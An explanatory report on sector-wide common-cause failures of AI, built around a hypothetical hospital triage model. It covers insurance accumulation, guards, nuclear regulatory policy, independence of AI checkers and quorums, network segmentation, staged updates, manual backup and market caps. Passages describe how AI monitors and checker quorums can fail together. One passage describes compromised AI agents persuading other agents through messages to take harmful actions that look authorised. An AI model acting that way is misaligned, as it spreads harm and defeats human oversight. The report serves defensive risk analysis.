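Insurers have a commercial reason to study joint failures, because a single event can lead to claims on many policies, which they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer covers 50 of the 200 hospitals for up to £10 million each. Any triage failure costs a hospital more than that, so the insurer expects to pay 0.003 × £10 million = £30,000 a year per hospital, or £1.5 million in total. But if the common fault occurs, the insurer owes £500 million at once, or 333 years of expected claims.

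To find such exposures, an insurer first records which suppliers each customer depends on. It then imagines an event, such as a three-day outage at one supplier, and estimates each affected customer's loss. It subtracts the part the customer has agreed to bear, caps the rest at the policy limit and adds up the results. By repeating this for many events and giving each a probability, the insurer can estimate the loss it expects to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. That figure helps it decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

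Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built such scenarios for cyberattacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for the same work on AI, but finds that nobody systematically tracks the basic facts this work would need, such as how many AI agents rely on the same three developers. It suggests that governments could prompt insurers to start. Each year, the US Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model one attack scenario, and it could choose one that involves AI.

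### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gave insurers a real case of accumulation. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies bear much of their own risk and their policies have low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, about 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber insurance premiums.

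Both companies published their estimates within days of the outage, so their figures come from models rather than paid claims. The top of CyberCube's range was nearly four times the bottom, even though the event had already happened. An estimate for an AI failure that has never happened should have a much wider range.

Cyber insurers could easily afford the outage, but it was a mild test because CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file quickly and many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours. Companies bore most of the cost themselves, and neither estimate includes what stranded passengers lost.

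### AI exclusions and proposals for wider cover

Many insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI failures the insurer never considered. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, it made up over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers covering AI typically set limits in the tens of millions of dollars and may exclude large outages at the developers of the underlying models. It recommends excluding losses from failures at those developers for now,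 because insurers cannot yet handle the accumulation. To enforce such an exclusion, an insurer would need detailed logs showing whether the developer's model or the customer's settings caused the failure.

In the hospital example, this exclusion would cut the insurer's expected claims from £30,000 to £10,000 per hospital and remove the £500 million exposure. But each hospital would have no cover for the common fault, which accounts for £400,000 of its £420,000 expected loss.

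*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer companies cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperated by sharing data on incidents and agreeing on common definitions. Because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide, insurers would set premiums partly by testing each customer's AI system, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. The report predicts that private insurers will cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, it suggests government support, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

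Its lead author, Cristian Trout, had already proposed making such insurance compulsory for leading AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover only catastrophic risks. Trout argues that insurers can make an industry safer by inspecting customers, paying for safety research and refusing to cover careless firms. But Trout cites critics who found that insurers had underpriced risks to win business and had helped customers hide damaging information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

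### Whether insurers can price a joint failure

Accumulation is arguably manageable today. Low limits and exclusions cap what insurers can lose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another model developer, and that developers replace their models so often that hidden faults have less time to build up. It also notes that nuclear insurers were rating accident risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants themselves.

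The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for an opaque model, because an inspector cannot examine its design in the same way. This leaves the insurer with a wide range of possible prices. If the yearly chance of the common fault could be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, the expected claims on a £10 million hospital policy could be between £11,000 and £210,000.

Even an insurer that knew the probability would need £500 million available in case all 50 hospitals claimed at once. If investors wanted 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost £40 million a year, or £800,000 per hospital for only £10 million of cover. Insurers reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes. If ten risks of similar size shared the capital equally, each hospital's share of the cost would fall to £80,000. This works only if the risks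 are unrelated. An AI failure that also caused a stock market crash could reduce the value of the insurer's investments just as the hospitals made their claims.

Insurers could therefore probably survive a joint AI failure today, largely because they would pay for so little of it. A low premium is not evidence that a hospital's triage model is safe, since the policy may exclude a fault shared with other users.

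## Ways to limit a sector-wide failure

Insurance would cover little of a joint failure today, so the sector has to make such a failure less likely or less harmful. In the 200-hospital example, nearly all of each hospital's £420,000 expected loss comes from the common fault, which has a 1 in 500 chance each year of costing the hospital £200 million. That cost falls if fewer hospitals fail at once.

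### Guards

A guard is a simpler system that monitors an AI component while it runs and overrides it when necessary. Because the guard is simple, engineers can understand and test it with conventional methods. They can base the safety claim on the guard and assume very little about the AI. For example, an opaque AI pilot can fly a drone within a fixed area if a conventional navigation system takes over whenever the drone approaches the boundary.

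Bloomfield and Rushby separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which uses the picture to decide what to do. Conventional software can often check the action, for example by calculating whether a self-driving car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian. But if the AI that builds the picture has missed the pedestrian, the software will calculate that the road is clear. A drone that can find its position without AI avoids this problem, but a car has no equally simple way to find pedestrians.

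A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 involved this kind of failure. An Uber test car's radar detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software kept switching between labels such as vehicle, bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on those predictions would have failed too. Developers now use better methods to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to guarantee that these methods work.

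The guard can instead have its own crude sensor, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when anything is close ahead. This covers only some dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard may also brake hard for harmless objects, such as an empty cardboard box.

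Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between a car's AI and its emergency brake, similar to one used in nuclear power stations. A station's control system runs the reactor. If conditions drift towards the safety limits, a limitation system brings them back while the reactor keeps running, and if that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. The car's middle layer could be a second AI with its own sensors that treats every object as an obstacle to avoid.

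If each car's AI causes ten emergencies a year and the brake fails in 1 in 10,000 of them, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one serious failure a year. If the middle layer resolved nine out of ten emergencies before the brake was needed, the fleet would have one serious failure every ten years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a situation that neither AI system can handle may also be unusually hard for the brake.

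Engineers can also simplify the guard's task. A shuttle bus on its own track does not need AI to recognise other traffic. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. One could use radar and emergency braking in traffic, and another could use longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways. The car would then need another very reliable device to recognise the conditions and select the right guard.

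Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, explains why guards are hard to build for complex AI. A guard can check whether an input is unlike those the AI learned from, but it usually has to learn what is normal from the same data. It can read the AI's confidence score, but that score usually comes from the model being checked. It can also restrict the output to a range that engineers know to be safe, but this gives up some of the benefit of using AI. Guards work best where conventional software can check an answer before anyone uses it. If an AI proposes designs and a simulator can reject the bad ones, the AI can be wrong most of the time and still be useful.

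A triage guard could send every patient on heart drugs to a nurse, whatever score the model gives. If a hospital sees 2,000 such patients a year and two of them have masked sepsis, nurses will assess 1,000 patients for each case they catch. A guard based on pulse would raise fewer alarms, but it would miss the same patients as the model because the drugs hold their pulse down. Either guard covers only a danger that somebody has anticipated. If the supplier delivers the guard and the model through the same update channel, one bad update could disable both.

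### How nuclear regulators treat common-cause failure

Benner and Arndt explain in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* that a reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, but in a software-based system they all run the same code. One mistake in that code can therefore disable every channel. Software specialists had proposed solutions, but these were not generally accepted, partly because of their cost. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended treating such a failure as possible but unlikely.

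The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy on common-cause failures dates from the 1990s, and the agency has since made it more flexible. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to justify their level of protection, even if the plant would then have no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved a modified version in May 2023.

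*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new rules. An applicant must consider each plausible common-cause failure of the digital system and show that the plant can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little to the risk. If the applicant cannot show this for a significant failure, the plant must have a diverse backup, one that is unlikely to have the same fault. The backup may do the same job or a different one. It may be automatic, or it may rely on operators if they have enough time to act.

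The control room must also have independent displays and controls so operators can start critical safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose an alternative if the plant would be comparably safe. NRC staff judge these assessments using the criteria in *BTP 7-19* (2024).

If a health regulator adopted the same approach, each hospital would have to assume that its triage model had failed and explain how it would sort patients without it. It would need the probability of the common fault only if it argued that the risk was too small to matter. A hospital could hardly defend that argument for an opaque model, so it would need a diverse backup. But the US policy applies to each plant separately. If the regulator copied it directly, 200 hospitals could each pass by planning to send their patients to a neighbouring hospital. A sector-wide rule would have to make each hospital assume that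 its neighbours had failed as well.

British regulators are still working out how to apply their rules to AI. According to Adelard, a nuclear operator could argue that an AI component's failures would do no harm, that other parts of the system would prevent the harm, or that the component would reduce greater risks than it creates. If the operator relies on other parts of the system, the final backup will usually be a person, because the operator would probably have used conventional software instead of AI if it could do the whole job.

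ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month trial in which regulators, nuclear companies and AI specialists examined two proposed uses of AI for image analysis. They found no fundamental conflict with existing rules, but ONR stresses that this finding is not a formal regulatory position and that safety would depend on the detailed design. ONR also reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, although AI combined with conventional technology could work in many nuclear applications.

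### Measuring whether checkers are independent

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, defines a checker's independence as having separate technical staff, management and funding. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all these conditions and still license the same model.

Ghanem proposes measuring independence instead. A tester gives the checker flawed work by the builder and flawed work that the builder had no part in, then divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws by its miss rate on the others. A result of 1 indicates independence, and a higher result means the checker is more likely to miss the builder's flaws than other flaws. The score applies to the pair, so the same checker may work well with one builder and badly with another.

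This is harder to measure when the checker is better. If the miss rates were 3 and 1 per cent, a tester would need nearly 800 flaws of each type for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The two sets must also be equally difficult, because if the other flaws were easier to spot, the score would rise even if the builder and checker had nothing in common.

Comparing vendors' names is a poor substitute for the measurement. Ghanem lists six things that a builder and checker can share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, software tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing another vendor changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestry, but often leaves the rest the same. If the written specification is wrong, for instance, every checker that uses it will approve the same mistake. Human checkers can also lose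 their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

Some organisations require several AI checkers to approve an important action. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) examine what happens when checkers follow the voting rules but approve the same wrong action. They propose using two measurements to set the number of approvals required. The first is the highest number of checkers that approve the same wrong action, excluding a small share of the worst cases, such as 1 per cent. The second is how many checkers might fail to support a correct action because they time out or wrongly reject it.

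Suppose seven checkers, none of them malicious, vote on each action. If at most three approve the same wrong action and at most two fail to approve a correct one, a rule requiring four or five approvals works. If a shared weakness means that as many as five can approve the same wrong action, the rule must require six approvals, but a correct action is guaranteed only five, so no voting rule is both safe and usable. Adding more checkers helps only if tests show that a smaller share of them fail together.

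### Different models with the same evidence

Checkers that reason differently can still fail together if they all receive the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count how many separate faults it would take to affect enough checkers to approve an action. If three out of five checkers must approve, and three of them read the same out-of-date sensor data, one fault is enough, even if all five are different models.

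Adding two more checkers does not help if three approvals are still enough, because the original three can still provide them all. Requiring four approvals would help, since a fault in the sensor data reaches only three checkers. Giving the checkers separate sources would also help, but those sources may have a common origin. If two data services that look independent both read the same database, one fault is enough where two would otherwise be needed.

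One model with several separate sources can therefore be safer against faults in the evidence than several models that share one source, though it would still be exposed to faults in the model itself. He and Yu establish these results by proof and by simulations in which they programmed how the faults spread. Their count is a worst case, because a checker that receives stale data might notice and refuse to approve. They have also prepared 120 tasks for testing real models.

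If a hospital runs two triage models on the same electronic record, a gap in the record can cause both to fail. For example, if the record omits a patient's heart drugs, both models may miss sepsis. Asking the patient what drugs they take would add a separate source of information, but it would take some staff time.

### Splitting a network into parts

When one compromised system can infect others, an operator can limit the damage by cutting the connections between groups of systems. Nagaraj and Lee analyse this with a standard model of epidemics. The outbreak dies out if each compromised system infects fewer than one other on average, but it can spread through much of the fleet if the average is above one.

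Let β be the average number infected by each compromised system, and *S* the share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches. A system escapes only if no infected system passes the compromise on to it. The number that would do so averages β*S*, and the chance that there are none is e^(−β*S*). Therefore:

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*)

If β is 1.5, *S* is about 58 per cent. Splitting the fleet into five isolated parts of equal size confines an outbreak to one part. It still reaches 58 per cent of that part, but this is only about 12 per cent of the fleet. With 200 hospitals, a large outbreak would reach about 23 instead of 117. (The formula describes very large fleets with random connections, so it is only a rough guide for groups of 40.)

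The split protects less of the fleet if an attacker enters several parts at once. Entering three could compromise 35 per cent of the fleet, and entering all five the full 58 per cent. Using different models may make each infection less likely. If that brought β below 1, a large outbreak could not develop in any part.

A compromised AI agent can also message another agent and may persuade it to do something harmful by making the request look authorised. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical connections, so the fleet looks safe. Messages add another 0.4, and the total of 1.2 allows an outbreak to reach 31 per cent of the fleet. This assumes that an agent misled by a message can then spread the compromise by either route. An operator has to divide the messaging as well as the technical connections, because an outbreak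 may otherwise cross the split through messages.

Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so an operator would have to measure β for its own network. Splitting the network can also cut off help. Hospitals that could not exchange records or patients, for example, would find it harder to cover for each other. Isolation also does not protect against a fault in a model that every part of the network runs.

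### Staged updates

A supplier can keep a new fault from reaching every hospital by sending each update to a few hospitals first and waiting before sending it to the rest. This precaution matters more for AI than for conventional software. Adelard warns that changing the data or training of a learned model can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so engineers cannot limit their tests to the part they altered.

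Suppose half of the 1 in 500 chance of a common fault comes from bad updates and half from other causes, such as cloud outages. If the supplier sends each update to ten hospitals first and this reveals nine out of ten disabling faults, the chance that a bad update disables all 200 hospitals falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year.

The loss when only ten hospitals fail is also much smaller. Assume that the loss per failing hospital rises in a straight line, from £20 million when one fails to £200 million when all do. Each of the ten would then lose about £28 million. Averaged over the sector, such failures cost about £1,300 per hospital a year. The expected loss becomes:

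£20,000 + (0.0011 × £200 million) + £1,300 = about £241,000

The model now passes the cost-benefit test. Even the first ten hospitals gain, because if they failed, the other 190 would usually still be working. The supplier should choose hospitals that are far apart, so that each has working neighbours.

The main drawback of staging is that it delays updates, including security repairs. Staging saves about £179,000 per hospital a year by cutting the yearly chance of a sector-wide failure by 0.0009. If slower security repairs raised the yearly chance of a sector-wide attack by the same amount, the gain would disappear. A supplier can exempt urgent repairs, as PyPI recommended for software packages, but bad updates can also get through this way, and the file that caused the CrowdStrike outage was a security update.

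A fault that needs a rare trigger can also go undetected in the first stage. Ten hospitals together see about 20 patients a year whose heart drugs mask sepsis, so a one-week trial has a 68 per cent chance of including none of them. Staging is therefore better at catching an update that stops triage immediately than one that makes it worse for a few patients. It does not protect against cloud outages, and a hospital that uses a model through a cloud service depends on the supplier to stage its changes.

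### Manual capacity

A hospital can limit the damage from any loss of AI triage by keeping enough staff who can do the work without it. Suppose the backup team from the earlier example, which costs £180,000 a year, reduces the loss in a joint failure from £200 million to £80 million. The expected loss from joint failures is then £160,000 a year. Adding £20,000 for isolated failures and £180,000 for the team brings the total to £360,000, which is still more than the model saves. The hospital would break even if the team reduced the joint loss to £50 million.

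Regular rehearsals by existing staff might give less protection but cost much less. If they cost £40,000 a year and reduced the joint loss to £110 million, the total would be £280,000 and the model would pass. These effects are hypothetical, but a regulator could measure the real ones by having a whole region do triage by hand for a day.

Demand for manual triage can rise just as the AI becomes less reliable. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a new pattern of illness makes a shared triage model less accurate while sending more serious cases to the staff who check the model.

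Manual skills also fade. ONR wants nuclear operators to consider how relying on AI will affect staff skills and awareness over the long term, especially where people make the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable. It suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during early operation, while operators are still learning about the risks. A hospital that dropped its rehearsals after a few good years would save £40,000 a year but gradually lose the protection they provide.

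Staff must also recognise when to take over, which is hard if the model gives wrong but plausible scores. Adelard wants operators to feel free to challenge an AI system even if an investigation finds nothing wrong. Checking afterwards may come too late for the patient. Nagaraj and Lee find that when harm is irreversible, later review does not reduce the expected shortfall, but requiring approval before the action can. In triage, a nurse could approve every decision to send a high-risk patient home. This takes time even when there is no sector-wide failure, but it also helps against isolated failures.

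### Caps on the share of a sector

A regulator could cap how many hospitals depend on the same component. This would go further than the EU and UK regimes for critical financial suppliers, which impose duties on large suppliers but do not limit how many firms rely on them. Nagaraj and Lee favour limiting shared dependence on any one foundation model before a problem occurs, because monitoring cannot remove the risk of a common shock.

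Suppose that a cap of 50 per cent divides the hospitals into two groups of 100, each with its own model, cloud service and update channel. Each group has a 1 in 500 chance a year of a common fault. By the straight-line assumption, a failure of one group costs each of its hospitals about £110 million. The expected loss per hospital falls to:

£20,000 + (1/500 × £110 million) = £240,000

Large failures become more frequent, with about a 1 in 250 chance each year that at least one of the two groups fails. But if the groups fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 250,000.

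The benefit depends on how good the second model is. A developer with fewer customers has less money for testing and sees fewer rare cases. With a joint loss of £110 million, adding a second model fails the hospitals' cost-benefit test if the annual probability of each model's common fault is above about 1 in 390. If it is above about 1 in 275, the hospitals would be worse off than with the original shared model.

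A cap on the wrong component achieves much less. If the two groups had different models but the same cloud service, and cloud outages made up half the risk, the expected loss would be £330,000 and the hospitals would still fail the test. A cap on vendors' shares would not be enough either, so the regulator would need a register of base models and cloud services. Even then, models from different developers may share some weaknesses, as the experiments on shared errors and attacks suggest.

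### Combining the measures

The model saves each hospital £300,000 a year, so a combination of measures passes a plain cost-benefit test if the remaining expected loss and the cost of the measures add up to less than that:

| Measure | Expected loss plus direct cost of the measure, per hospital a year |
|---|---|
| None | £420,000 |
| Backup team | £360,000 |
| Rehearsals | £280,000 |
| Staged updates | £241,000 |
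| Cap of 50 per cent | £240,000 |
| Staged updates and rehearsals | £182,000 |
| Staged updates, rehearsals and cap | £128,000 |

(The last row assumes that rehearsals reduce the loss by the same percentage, 45 per cent, whether one group fails or both do. The table leaves out any harm from delayed repairs and any difference in quality between the two models.)

Staged updates and rehearsals let the hospitals keep a single model, with its pooled testing and experience of rare cases. A cap loses some of those benefits. It saves £180,000 per hospital a year on its own, but only about £54,000 once the other two measures are in place. That £54,000 gain would disappear if the second model saved each of its 100 hospitals about £109,000 a year less than the first.

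The legal test may still favour a cap. After paying for rehearsals, each hospital gains £260,000 a year from the model. With a disproportion factor of two, it may keep the model only if the expected loss is no more than half of that, or £130,000. Staged updates and rehearsals leave an expected loss of about £142,000, which is too high. Adding the cap reduces the expected loss to about £88,000.

A cap also provides a margin for error when nobody knows the probability of a joint failure. If cloud outages and other causes had a 1 in 400 chance of disabling triage each year, instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the total with staged updates and rehearsals would be about £347,000, and the model would fail the plain test. Adding the cap would reduce the total to about £218,000, and the model would pass.
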